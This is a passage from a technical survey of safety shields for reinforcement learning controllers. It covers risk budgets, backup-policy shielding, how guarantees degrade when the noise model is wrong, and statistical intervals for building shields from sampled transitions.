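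If the designer ignores the noise, the correction method matters a lot. Projection moves the robot from 0.8 m exactly to the edge of the platform, so symmetric noise will push it off about half the time. Replacing the action with −0.5 moves the robot to 0.3 m, which is 0.7 m from the edge.

### A robot beside a cliff

Random replacement can rule out every command even when errors are rare. Suppose a robot is on a grid path one cell wide, with a cliff on one side and a wall on the other. It can command a move forwards, backwards, towards the wall or towards the cliff. With probability 90% it executes the command. Otherwise it executes one of the four moves at random, possibly the commanded one. Even if it never commands a move towards the cliff, it falls with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% at each step. Over 40 steps, the risk is

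1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 64%.

These numbers depend on what "at random" means. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses grids where an error always picks one of the three other directions. A 10% error rate then gives a risk of 3.3% per step and 74% over 40 steps.

An absolute shield, which permits only actions that carry no risk, would block all four commands here, because each can end in a fall. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is absolute because it blocks every action after which the environment could force a violation. A wider field would not help, because on any field of limited width a long enough run of errors can carry the robot over the edge from any cell.

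The risk still varies greatly from cell to cell. If the path is two cells wide and the robot walks along the inner row, stepping back whenever an error moves it to the outer row, its risk of falling within 40 steps drops from 64% to about 2.5%. An absolute shield cannot use this difference because it treats all risks alike. Limiting the risk of each step doesn't work either, since a 3% limit would permit all 40 steps along the edge. The shield has to track the risk over the whole run and limit the total.

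### A risk budget for the whole run

The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues shields a learned policy in finite MDPs whose transition probabilities are known. It adds the robot's remaining risk budget to the state as q, the highest probability of failure that the robot may still incur.

Before training, the method computes β(s), the lowest probability of ever failing that any controller can achieve from state s. In failure states, β is 1. At each step the policy then chooses an action a, together with a budget q′(s′) for each state s′ that might follow. The shield permits this choice if

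- q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every possible next state s′, and
- the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × q′(s′) over all next states is at most q.

The first condition prevents the policy from assigning a state a budget that no controller could meet. The second keeps the average budget passed on from exceeding the robot's current budget. The policy may also choose at random among several actions, and the second condition then applies to the average over those actions.

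Suppose the robot is on the narrow path beside the cliff, with a budget of 5% and two steps left in the run. A fall counts as a budget of 1, so the budget q′ for surviving the next step must satisfy

0.025 × 1 + 0.975 × q′ ≤ 0.05.

The robot can therefore keep at most 2.56% of risk budget, which is just enough for the second step. If the run had three steps left, the lowest achievable risk would be 7.3%, so the shield would not have let the robot enter the path with a budget of 5%.

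The policy can also divide its budget unevenly. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to the cliff path or to open ground where the robot cannot fall. With a budget of 5%, the policy can assign 10% to the cliff path and 0% to the open ground. If the robot ends up on the path, it can take four steps there instead of two.

Induction on the number of steps shows that these conditions limit the risk of the whole run. Let F(s, q, n) be the probability of failing within n steps from state s with budget q. We show that F(s, q, n) ≤ q. For n = 0, this holds because F is 0 in allowed states and the budget is 1 in failure states. Now suppose it holds for n. For any allowed state, F(s, q, n + 1) is the average of F(s′, q′(s′), n) over the next states. This is at most the average of q′(s′), which the second condition limits to q. The bound therefore holds for every n, so the probability that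 a run ever fails is at most its starting budget.

The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses among the permitted options, so the guarantee also holds during training. However, it limits the probability of failure for each run separately. If that limit is 1%, about ten of 1,000 training runs may end in failure.

The computed values of β must not be too low. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches β from below, so stopping early could leave the robot in a state where no action fits its budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound, and build the shield from that bound.

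The experiments covered a data buffer, several grids and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with allowed failure probabilities between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded policies stayed within these limits during and after training. In one grid, the robot had to get past a field of lava with a 4% error rate and a total risk of at most 1%. A single step beside the lava carries a risk of 1.3%, so any route certain to include one exceeds the limit. The shielded policy found a safe route but took much longer to learn it than the unshielded policy did to learn the direct one.

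This guarantee requires the exact probabilities of everything that affects safety. Other methods, such as Brorholt's adaptive shield from 2026, estimate them from data. *ProSh* (2025) also uses budgets but replaces β with a learned estimate of future safety costs. The policy may exceed its budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error of the estimate and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, the excess can be 99 times Δ, so the estimate has to be very accurate.

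### Backup policies instead of a precomputed safe set

Computing β for every state is impractical for a machine with a dozen continuous state variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposes a shield that doesn't need a safe set for the whole state space. It relies on a backup policy, such as braking to a standstill, and a terminal set of states in which the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely.

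At each step, the shield simulates the policy's proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated run stays in the allowed set and ends in the terminal set, the shield allows the action. If not, the backup takes over. This is safe because the shield tested the same manoeuvre before it approved the previous action. If the system starts in a state from which the backup works, it always remains in such a state.

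These states form a safe set, usually smaller than the viability kernel because it depends on one particular backup. For the car, full braking is the best possible backup, so the two sets are the same. If the backup braked at only 2.5 m/s², the shield would intervene at 20 m instead of 10 m when the car travels at 10 m/s.

Model predictive shielding can also intervene too early because it only considers switching to the backup after the next step. In 2023, Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced gatekeeper, which considers many switching times. It simulates running the policy for a time T and then the backup, and looks for the longest T, up to some horizon, for which the whole run is safe. If it finds one, the policy stays in control. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is the special case in which T is always one control interval.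 Gatekeeper therefore accepts the policy in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others.

Kim and colleagues show the difference in a simulated hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s, while the robot can move at only 1.5 m/s. The robot is safe in a side pocket and in the goal area. Halfway to the goal, it may be too late to return to the pocket but still have time to reach the goal before the obstacle arrives. Model predictive shielding does not check that far ahead, so it kept sending the robot back to the pocket. Gatekeeper waited for the obstacle to pass and then let the robot go. Over five trials, gatekeeper left the task controller in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal. Model predictive shielding left the controller in charge 55.3% of the time, and the robot never reached the goal. A third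 method, which uses the same backup to project the command, left the controller's command unchanged only 28.8% of the time.

These trials used a simple hand-written task controller and noise-free simulations. Gatekeeper's search took about 11 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but testing all the switching times in parallel removed the difference.

Noise affects gatekeeper more than these results suggest. Once gatekeeper has found a safe switching time, it can follow that plan for a while without searching again. In the hallway, the plans let the controller continue for six seconds on average. Such a plan remains valid if there is no noise, but noise gradually moves the robot away from the simulated path, and the backup may no longer work from the robot's actual position.

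### Why the backup needs its own proof

Bastani assumes known dynamics without noise. Under that assumption, the real system behaves exactly as simulated, so one successful simulated run proves that the backup works. If noise changes the action after the shield has selected it, that run is only one of many possible outcomes. A car whose brakes are weaker than in the simulation can hit a wall even though, according to the shield's model, it switched to the backup in time.

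A proof for the backup has to show that it brings the system to the terminal set despite the noise and then keeps it there. Keeping it there can be harder, because the backup may have to keep acting. A parked car may need no further commands, but a hovering drone does, and each command is noisy. If the noise is Gaussian, the drone will eventually leave any bounded terminal set.

For bounded noise, the engineer can surround the planned backup path with a tube, a moving set in which a robust controller keeps the system as long as the noise stays within its bound. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) certifies its backup with such a tube and requires the whole tube to lie in the allowed set. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) instead assumes that the user already knows a suitable backup set. A distributionally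 robust version of gatekeeper covers a family of noise distributions.

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate the tube by sampling from a known noise distribution. Their backup plans a path to a resting point and then corrects its course as it goes. To test it, the shield

1. disturbs the predicted next state at random, because the policy's own action is noisy too,
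2. simulates the backup from there many times with random noise,
3. fits a box around the simulated deviations from the planned path at each step, and
4. approves the action if the planned path, widened by these boxes, stays in the allowed set and ends in the terminal set.

With enough samples, each box contains the real deviation with probability at least 1 − ε, at a confidence level of 1 − δ. Both ε and δ add up over the steps of the backup, so a backup that lasts T steps fails with probability at most (T + 1)ε, at a confidence level of 1 − (T + 1)δ.

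The experiments used 1,500 simulated runs on systems with four state variables. For these numbers, the paper's formula, corrected to count both sides of a box in each dimension, gives an ε of about 20% at 99% confidence. The permitted failure probability reaches 100% after five steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee for runs of ordinary length. To save time, Li and Bastani also computed the boxes only once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They acknowledge that such shortcuts break the guarantee.

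The robust shield kept the system safe in every test on a pole balanced on a cart and on two models of a particle moving among obstacles. The original version of model predictive shielding, which assumes no noise, still failed in some runs and was only slightly safer than the unshielded policy. On the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. Each task was tested on 50 scenarios with three random seeds, so even with no observed failures, the true failure rate could be up to 2% at 95% confidence.

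Even with enough samples, the theorem covers only one step at a time. If the backup works from the current state, it will very probably work from the next one. Li and Bastani acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety for all time. In 2021, Bastani, Li and Xu published a related method called statistical model predictive shielding.

How often the shield hands control to the backup also matters, because the risk of each handover adds up over a run, just as the risk of each step does. To keep the risk of a run with 50 handovers below 1%, each handover can have at most a 0.02% chance of failing. Showing this at 95% confidence by simulation alone would take about 15,000 handovers with no failures.

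## How a guarantee degrades when the noise model is wrong

A simulated test of a backup policy draws its noise from the engineer's own model, so even 15,000 successful handovers are no evidence that the model is correct. In experiments with shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues confirmed that errors in the model can break a guarantee. How much a guarantee weakens depends on both the kind and the size of the error.

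### The total variation bound

The most general bound compares the true and assumed distributions of the next state. It uses their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most ε in every state, for the command the controller issues there. The safety probabilities over N steps then differ by at most

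1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ Nε.

The proof uses a coupling, which simulates the true and assumed systems together while keeping each system's own distribution unchanged. The two systems' probability densities for the next state overlap in an area of at least 1 − ε. With probability equal to that area, the coupling draws one state from the overlap and uses it for both systems. Otherwise, it draws a separate state for each system from the rest of that system's density.

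Both systems start in the same state. While they are together, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − ε, so they stay together for all N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴺ. If they never separate, either both fail or both stay safe, so their failure probabilities differ by at most the probability that they separate.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this bound for Markov chains with finite or continuous state spaces. The bound covers whole sequences of states, so it also applies to tasks such as reaching a goal within N steps without failing first. In the paper's test on a simplified weather model, the bound allowed an error of a few thousandths over three days, and the actual error was 0.0004.

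They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one system never reaches a certain state, and the other jumps to it with probability ε at each step. The same mismatch arises when an engineer's model omits a rare actuator fault that leads straight to failure. If the fault has a probability of 0.1% per step, the model predicts no failures, while the real system fails in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps.

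The two distributions have to be close for every event, and Bian and Abate show how a weaker test fails. Suppose 101 states have failure risks of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and an engineer treats two states as similar if their risks differ by at most 1%. Each state is similar to its neighbours, so a test that compares only whole groups of linked states puts all 101 in one group. The test then cannot distinguish a system that always moves to the safest state from one that always moves to the most dangerous state, because both enter the group with certainty.

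### A controller that recentres the state

The bound is often far too loose. Take again the state that has to stay between −1 and 1, with a controller that aims for 0 at every step, so that the next state equals the noise. The engineer assumes Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.25. A step then fails only if the noise is more than four standard deviations from zero, and about 6% of runs fail within 1,000 steps. The true noise may be different:

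| True noise | Distance from assumed noise | Failures per step | Failures in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.25 | 0 | 0.006% | 6% |
| The same, with a constant bias of 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.016% | 15% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.086% | 58% |
| Laplace, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.35% | 97% |
| Uniform, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

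Underestimating the standard deviation of the noise by 0.05 makes a failure more than 13 times as likely at each step. At ten steps per second, the average time to the first failure drops from 26 minutes to about 2 minutes.

The two Gaussians are about 0.09 apart in total variation. From the twelfth step on, the bound Nε exceeds 1 and gives no information. At that step, the exact form, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, allows the true and assumed failure probabilities to differ by 67 percentage points, although the true failure probability is only about 1%. After about 60 steps, the exact form gives no information either, because its sum with the assumed failure probability exceeds 1.

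Over 1,000 steps, even a better proof would not give a useful guarantee if it relied on total variation. Bian and Abate consider an observer who sees one run and guesses which of two equally likely models produced it. The best guess is right with probability ½ + ½D, where D is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions of whole runs. A thousand noise values are more than enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.25 from one of 0.30, so D is almost 1. But nearly all of the evidence that distinguishes the models comes from ordinary noise values that cause no failures.

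The distance from the assumed noise is also a poor predictor of failures. Uniform noise is the furthest away, yet it never causes a failure because it never exceeds 0.43. The wider Gaussian is the closest of the four alternatives, but it causes failures in more than half of all runs.

*Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (2025) applies the same bound to infinite runs by giving later steps less weight. If the weight halves at each step, a per-step distance of 0.09 adds up to at most about 0.16 over a run of any length. This bound is of little use for safety because a crash at step 1,000 gets almost no weight.

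### Why tails matter more than overall fit

A sharper bound counts only the errors in the noise model that affect safety. Let V(x, n) be the probability, under the assumed noise, that the given controller keeps the system safe for n more steps from state x. If we replace the assumed noise with the true noise one step at a time, each replacement changes the safety probability by at most the largest difference, over all states, between the average of V at the next state under the assumed noise and its average under the true noise. The total error in the safety probability is at most the sum of these differences.

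In the recentring example, V is the same at every allowed state, so only the probability of landing outside the allowed set matters. That probability differs by about 0.0008 per step between the two Gaussians. The sharper bound therefore allows a difference of 80 percentage points over 1,000 steps, while the actual difference is just over 50. In most systems, V falls towards the edge of the allowed set, so errors in the middle of the noise distribution matter as well.

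It is hard to judge a distribution's tails, where its rare large values lie, from how well it fits logged noise. About 95% of Gaussian noise and about 94% of Laplace noise lies within two standard deviations of the mean, but the Laplace distribution has 55 times as much probability beyond four standard deviations. Even when the noise is Gaussian, small errors in the estimated standard deviation matter. If the edge of the safe set is four standard deviations away, underestimating the standard deviation by 1% makes the actual risk per step about 18% higher than calculated.

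Some recent guarantees state what they assume about the tail. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability of leaving the safe set with a tail function of the form

A exp(−(δ/b)^α),

where δ is the size of a deviation, A and b are constants, and α sets how fast large deviations become rare. Gaussian tails have α = 2 and exponential tails have α = 1. Suppose the exponential factor is one in a hundred at some distance. At twice that distance it is one in 100 million for a Gaussian tail, but only one in 10,000 for an exponential tail. An engineer who wrongly assumes a Gaussian tail will therefore expect too much from a larger safety margin.

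Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, build a safety filter that needs only certain quantiles of the noise, which are the values the noise stays below with given probabilities. Errors in the rest of the distribution do not affect the guarantee, but these quantiles lie far out in the tail. In the recentring example, limiting the risk to 1% over 1,000 steps requires that the noise cross each edge with probability at most one in 200,000 per step. The allowed set would then have to extend to ±1.10 for Gaussian noise and to ±2.03 for Laplace noise with the same standard deviation.

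### Bias and persistent noise

A constant bias of 0.1 does fairly little harm in the recentring example because the controller corrects the state at every step. Without that correction, bias accumulates. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) compares two random walks that move up or down by 1 at each step. The first moves up with probability ½, the second with probability ½ + ε. The fair walk oscillates forever, while the biased walk drifts to infinity, however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, the biased walk drifts by an average of 0.02 per step, and after 2,500 steps the total drift is as large as the typical random spread.

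Noise can also persist for a while and then change. Teuwen and colleagues rule this out by assuming independent noise. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) makes the same assumption, although its method doesn't require the engineer to know the noise distribution.

Suppose the controller can recentre the state only at every fourth step, and each step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum of four has a standard deviation of 0.25. The edge of the allowed set is then four standard deviations away, and about 1.6% of runs fail within 1,000 steps. If the same error instead lasts for all four steps, a histogram of the single-step errors would look the same, but the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The edge is then two standard deviations away, and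 the state leaves the allowed set before 4.6% of the corrections. On average, the system fails after 22 corrections, or about nine seconds at ten steps per second.

Persistent noise can also make failure less likely. If the controller recentres at every step and the noise stays the same throughout a run, only 0.006% of runs fail instead of 6%, because a run that doesn't fail at the first step won't fail later.

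Even when the model has the right overall standard deviation, the risk at a particular step can be far higher than it predicts. Suppose each noise value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new independent part, and the overall standard deviation is still 0.25. If the state is now 0.9, the next noise value will be 0.81 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The probability of failing at the next step is then about 4%, roughly 640 times what the independent model gives for every state. The coupling argument also does not apply, because it needs the true and assumed distributions to be close after every possible history.

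An engineer who knows about this correlation can have the controller subtract 0.9 times the last noise value in advance, which leaves only the new part of the noise. The edge is then about nine standard deviations away, and failure becomes practically impossible.

### A changed noise strength in continuous time

Nishimura and Hoshino study a controller designed for Brownian noise of strength c when the true strength is c′. If the control force has no limit, their controller pushes the system away from the edge of the safe set with a drift of about c²/h at distance h. They prove that it still keeps the system safe with probability one if c′ is smaller than c.

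The growth rates that So and colleagues derived show that the guarantee also holds under somewhat stronger noise. The drift has to be at least half of c′²/h, so c′ can be up to √2 times c, or about 41% larger. Beyond that point, the guarantee fails abruptly rather than gradually, and the system reaches the edge with positive probability.

Guarantees for actuators with limits weaken gradually when the noise model is wrong. For the climbing drone, under a constant maximum drift U away from the edge, the probability of ever reaching the edge from distance h is exp(−2Uh/c²), where c is the assumed noise strength. If the true noise strength is ac, the exponent is divided by a², so a failure probability p becomes p^(1/a²).

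In an example by Nishimura and Hoshino, U = 1, c = 0.1 and h is about 0.01, which gives a safety probability of 86.2%. If the noise is half as strong as assumed, the probability rises to 99.96%. Their result covers only noise that is weaker than assumed, but in this example the same formula also works for stronger noise. With 20% more noise than assumed, the probability falls to about 75%.

Small risks are more sensitive to such errors. For the drone that climbs at full speed from a height of 3 m, 20% more noise raises the risk of touching the ground sixfold, from 0.25% to about 1.6%. In the example above, the same error less than doubles the failure probability.

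Nishimura and Hoshino present 86.2% as the probability of staying safe forever, but their proof follows the system only until it leaves a narrow zone next to the edge of the safe set. Outside that zone, their controller stops pushing at full force, and the system can return. In their simulated example, the controller steers the system towards a distance of 0.1 from the edge, so the system keeps returning to the zone and eventually fails with probability one. The 86.2% figure is correct for a controller that always pushes at full force.

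### ProSh and noise in the executed policy

*ProSh*, the shield built on a learned cost estimate, has no explicit noise model, but its guarantee weakens as the error in that estimate grows. The paper's main safety theorem allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the estimate and a cost t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. A later remark gives an excess of γΔ/(1 − γ), about half as large. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the theorem allows an excess of 400Δ.

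Another result, Theorem 5, deals with noise in the policy itself. Suppose a policy π₁ has expected discounted cost C(π₁), and no single step can cost more than c_max. At each step, the system follows π₁ with probability 1 − ξ and some other policy with probability ξ. The theorem states that the cost of this mixture is at most

C(π₁) + ξ c_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ)].

A coupling gives the same formula. The mixture runs alongside π₁, with identical outcomes until the mixture first uses the other policy. This happens after t steps with probability ξ(1 − ξ)ᵗ, and from then on the discounted cost is at most γᵗc_max/(1 − γ). Summing these bounds over all t, weighted by their probabilities, gives the extra term.

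The extra term is large for realistic values. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.995, the total cost of any policy is at most 200. If the other policy acts on 1% of steps, the bound rises by 134, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 or 10. The increase stays below 1 only if the other policy acts on at most about one step in 40,000.

Theorem 5 suits random replacement, where most actions go through unchanged. During training, however, *ProSh* adds Gaussian noise to every action after the shield has acted. Almost every executed action then differs from the approved one, so ξ is 1 and the extra term is 200, the highest possible cost. *ProSh* concludes that "the policy used for sampling is also safe", but Theorem 5 does not support this for Gaussian noise. A useful bound would have to take into account that a small change in an action usually changes the cost only slightly.

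The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. In two running tasks with a speed limit, *ProSh* stayed within its cost limit throughout training, despite the added noise. It did so less consistently in four navigation tasks. Each task was run with three random seeds. All the experiments used the same noise setting, so they don't show how quickly safety would decline with stronger noise.

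### Shields tested at a different noise level

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, tested a shield at the noise level used in training and at weaker and stronger levels. A simulated one-legged robot had to hop 6 m without falling. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a backup policy would complete the task without failing, and the shield handed control to the backup when this estimate fell below 99%. During training, random disturbances changed the robot's velocity by up to 0.15 m/s. The test used 100 trials for each of 11 random seeds.

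| Largest disturbance | Failures without shield | Failures with shield | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 2.9% | 0.9% | 69% |
| 0.15 m/s, as in training | 9.2% | 2.8% | 70% |
| 0.20 m/s | 16.9% | 9.0% | 47% |

Fontanari and colleagues point out that the gap between the shielded and unshielded policies widened from 6.4 to 7.9 percentage points at the highest noise level. But at that level the shielded robot fell more than three times as often as it did at the training level, and the shield prevented a smaller share of failures. Results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points for the shielded robot at the highest level.

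The shielded robot missed the 99% target even at the noise level used in training. Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the main policy took it into states that were rare in the training data. An error in the noise model can add to errors the shield already has.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) tested a learned shield on a simulated four-legged robot under several levels of action noise and external pushes. A group of neural networks predicts whether the robot will avoid failure over the next several steps, and the shield gives more weight to the pessimistic predictions. The robot succeeded more often with this shield than with one that looks only one step ahead, or with an unshielded policy trained under varied conditions. Looking further ahead helped the shield catch failures that build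 up slowly, but made training harder and could make the shield too cautious in new conditions. Because the training included random disturbances, these results are weaker evidence about noise that the designers left out.

Assuming more noise than the log shows is a precaution, but assuming too much may leave the shield with no permitted action. Mestres and colleagues simulated safety filters based on several probability bounds and increased the standard deviation of the noise. As the noise increased, the filters that allowed fewer failures were generally the first to stop finding a permitted command.

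## Building a shield from sampled transitions

If the only uncertainty in a noise model comes from having a limited number of samples, an engineer can use statistics to choose the size of the safety margin. The engineer samples transitions, computes a range for each transition probability, and builds the shield for the worst probabilities in those ranges.

### Why best estimates are too optimistic

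Using the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities usually underestimates the risk of the action the controller chooses. Each frequency is right on average, but a controller that minimises estimated risk favours actions whose estimates are too low. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions, each of which makes it fall with probability 1%, and an engineer tests each action 100 times. A given action shows no falls with probability 37%, so at least one of the ten shows none with probability 99%. The controller then picks such an action and treats it as free of risk. If the robot repeats that action for 100 steps, it falls with probability 63%.

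Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to select one whose risk is underestimated. More data reduces this error but does not remove it. With 10,000 tests per action, the lowest of the ten estimates still averages only about 0.85%. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) warns that planning directly on an estimated model can produce unsafe policies. It recommends planning for the worst model in a set, which gives a lower bound on the true value if the set contains the true model.

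### An interval for one probability

The 2026 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues applies this idea to shields. It starts by sampling every combination of state and action in a simulator. Suppose a robot is told to move forward 1,000 times from the same cell, and slips 3 times. The best estimate of the slip probability is 0.003. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the values that are compatible with this count. For an allowed error τ, its limits are

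- the slip probability at which 3 or more slips would occur with probability τ/2, and
- the slip probability at which 3 or fewer slips would occur with probability τ/2.

For τ = 5%, the interval runs from 0.00062 to 0.0087, so the true risk could be almost three times the best estimate. For k slips in n trials, the limits are

lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1) and upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k),

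where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. If k = 0 the lower limit is 0, and if k = n the upper limit is 1. Whatever the true probability is, an interval computed in this way contains it with probability at least 1 − τ.

The choice of interval strongly affects how much data the method needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, gives an upper limit of 0.046 for the same 3 slips. Lowering that limit to 0.0087 would take about 56,000 trials with the same slip rate. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for this reason. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft called the statistical methods of the leading algorithms for such problems "quite naive" in *What Are the Odds?* (2024).

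A shield relies on many intervals. If each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, up to 500 out of 10,000 will be wrong on average. The method therefore divides the total allowed error probability by the number of intervals. To be 95% confident that all 10,000 are right, the engineer sets τ, the error probability allowed for each interval, to 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. This works because the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors are related.

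When the allowed error is 10,000 times smaller, the interval for 3 slips in 1,000 trials widens to between about 0.000025 and 0.020. Its upper limit is only 2.3 times as high as before.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

For each state and action, the intervals define a set of distributions over next states: all those that respect every interval and add up to 1. An MDP with such sets in place of exact probabilities is a robust MDP. The method computes the lowest risk of failure that a controller can guarantee, which satisfies

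β(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′) β(s′),

where P ranges over the set for state s and action a, and β is 1 in failure states. The worst P fills the most dangerous next states first, as in the interval Markov chains used for finite abstractions. The shield then restricts the policy through risk budgets, as in the version for known probabilities, but it uses the worst P to calculate the average budget passed on.

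For example, the robot on the narrow path beside the cliff falls with probability 2.5% per step. A risk budget of 5% allows it to take two steps, since their true combined risk is 4.9%. But an engineer who sees 25 falls in 1,000 samples gets an upper limit of about 3.7% on the probability of falling per step, at τ = 5%. The worst-case risk of two steps is then about 7%, so the shield keeps the robot off the path. Showing that the two-step risk is below 5% would take about 900,000 samples, because the true risk is very close to the budget. With a budget of 6%, about 4,000 samples would be enough.

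Long runs need more data. The next table shows an action that never failed in testing, with a 5% error shared across 10,000 transitions. The last column assumes the robot repeats the action 100 times.

| Samples, all without failure | Upper limit per step | Worst-case risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 0.064% | 6.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.013% | 1.3% |

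If β at the starting state exceeds the permitted risk, the method cannot build a shield at all.

Some of this caution is avoidable in principle. The method chooses the worst probabilities separately for every state and action, even when the same motor causes the slips in every cell. An engineer who is sure that all cells have the same slip rate could pool their samples and get a much narrower interval. Choosing the probabilities separately keeps the computation fast, though. If the sets of possible probabilities may depend on one another in arbitrary ways, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

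### Confidence and safety probability

By the soundness theorem, if every true transition distribution lies in its set, then every policy that the shield permits has a failure probability of at most p. This condition holds with probability at least 1 − ψτ, where ψ is the number of transitions.

The confidence level and the failure probability p mean different things. Suppose the confidence level is 95% and p is 1%. If 100 engineers each collected their own data and built a shield, about 95 or more of them would have sets that contain the truth, and their robots would fail in at most 1% of runs. The theorem gives no guarantee for the others. A robot with a bad shield may fail in every run, and running it for longer does not reduce its failure rate. Before the data are collected, the overall probability that a given run will fail is at most 5% + 1% = 6%. To make failure very unlikely, an engineer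 must therefore raise both the confidence level and the safety probability.

The confidence level is also valid only if the engineer fixed the number of samples in advance. Engineers often collect some data, find the shield too restrictive, and collect more. If an engineer made ten independent attempts at 95% confidence and kept the most permissive shield, the probability that at least one attempt had a wrong interval could be as high as 40%. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) develops intervals for this situation. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so the engineer may check after every sample and stop at any time.

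### How much reward the shield costs

Wide intervals make the shield restrictive, but they do not weaken the soundness theorem. A second theorem limits the reward lost. It compares the best policy that is safe in the true system with the best policy that the shield permits. The loss is at most a fraction ε of the whole range of possible discounted rewards. If the engineer solves the robust MDP exactly, then

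ε = γ^T + (Tη + Δ)/(κ + Tη + Δ),

for whichever number of steps T gives the smallest value. Here

- γ is the discount factor for rewards,
- η is the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any member of its set,
- Δ is the largest difference between the lowest achievable risks in the learned and the true model, and
- κ is the spare safety: some policy stays safe with probability at least 1 − p + κ in every model in the set.

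The proof follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. The switch affects only rewards after step T, which account for at most γ^T of the range. By the coupling argument from the previous section, the safety probability over those T steps can differ between the true and the learned model by up to Tη. The policy may therefore miss the safety limit by Tη + Δ in the learned model. To make up for this, the proof sometimes uses the policy with spare safety instead, and the second term is the probability of using it.

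Because the model error is multiplied by the number of steps, the theorem gives a small bound on the loss only when the estimates are very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.05, and ignoring Δ, the loss is at most 1.4% of the range for η = 0.000001, 41% for η = 0.0001, and 99% for η = 0.01. For an action that slips 10% of the time, about 20,000 samples give an error of 0.01, with the allowed error shared over 10,000 transitions. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the data grows, but it gives only a weak bound at realistic sample sizes.

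### Transitions that never appeared in the data

No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. If an action never led to failure in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on its probability of failure at τ = 5% is 0.37%. After a million trials without failure, it is 0.00037%. In the robust MDP, any action in any state might therefore lead straight to failure, even when the robot is in an open field, and these small risks add up over a run.

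Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to assume that the engineer knows the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. All other transitions get probability zero. This is reasonable if physics rules out the missing transitions, such as a jump across several cells of a grid. Brorholt's adaptive shield relies on the same assumption.

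The second is to assume a minimum probability p_min for every transition that can happen. The method adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of the next states it has seen. If the total exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so no other next state is possible. When the graph is unknown, the allowed error has to cover every pair of states for every action, which is 253,125 transitions on a grid with 225 cells and 5 actions. On that grid, if an action always leads to the same cell, ruling out any other outcome takes about 1,600 samples for p_min = 1% and about 16,000 for p_min = 0.1%. Actions with several outcomes need more samples because each outcome's lower limit is below its true probability, and these gaps add up.

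The data cannot confirm either assumption. Suppose an engineer sets p_min to 1%, but a rare actuator fault leads to failure with probability 0.01% per step. There is an 85% chance that the fault does not appear in 1,600 samples. The method then treats it as impossible, even though it would cause a failure in about 10% of 1,000-step runs.

### Tests on streaming, grids and Pacman

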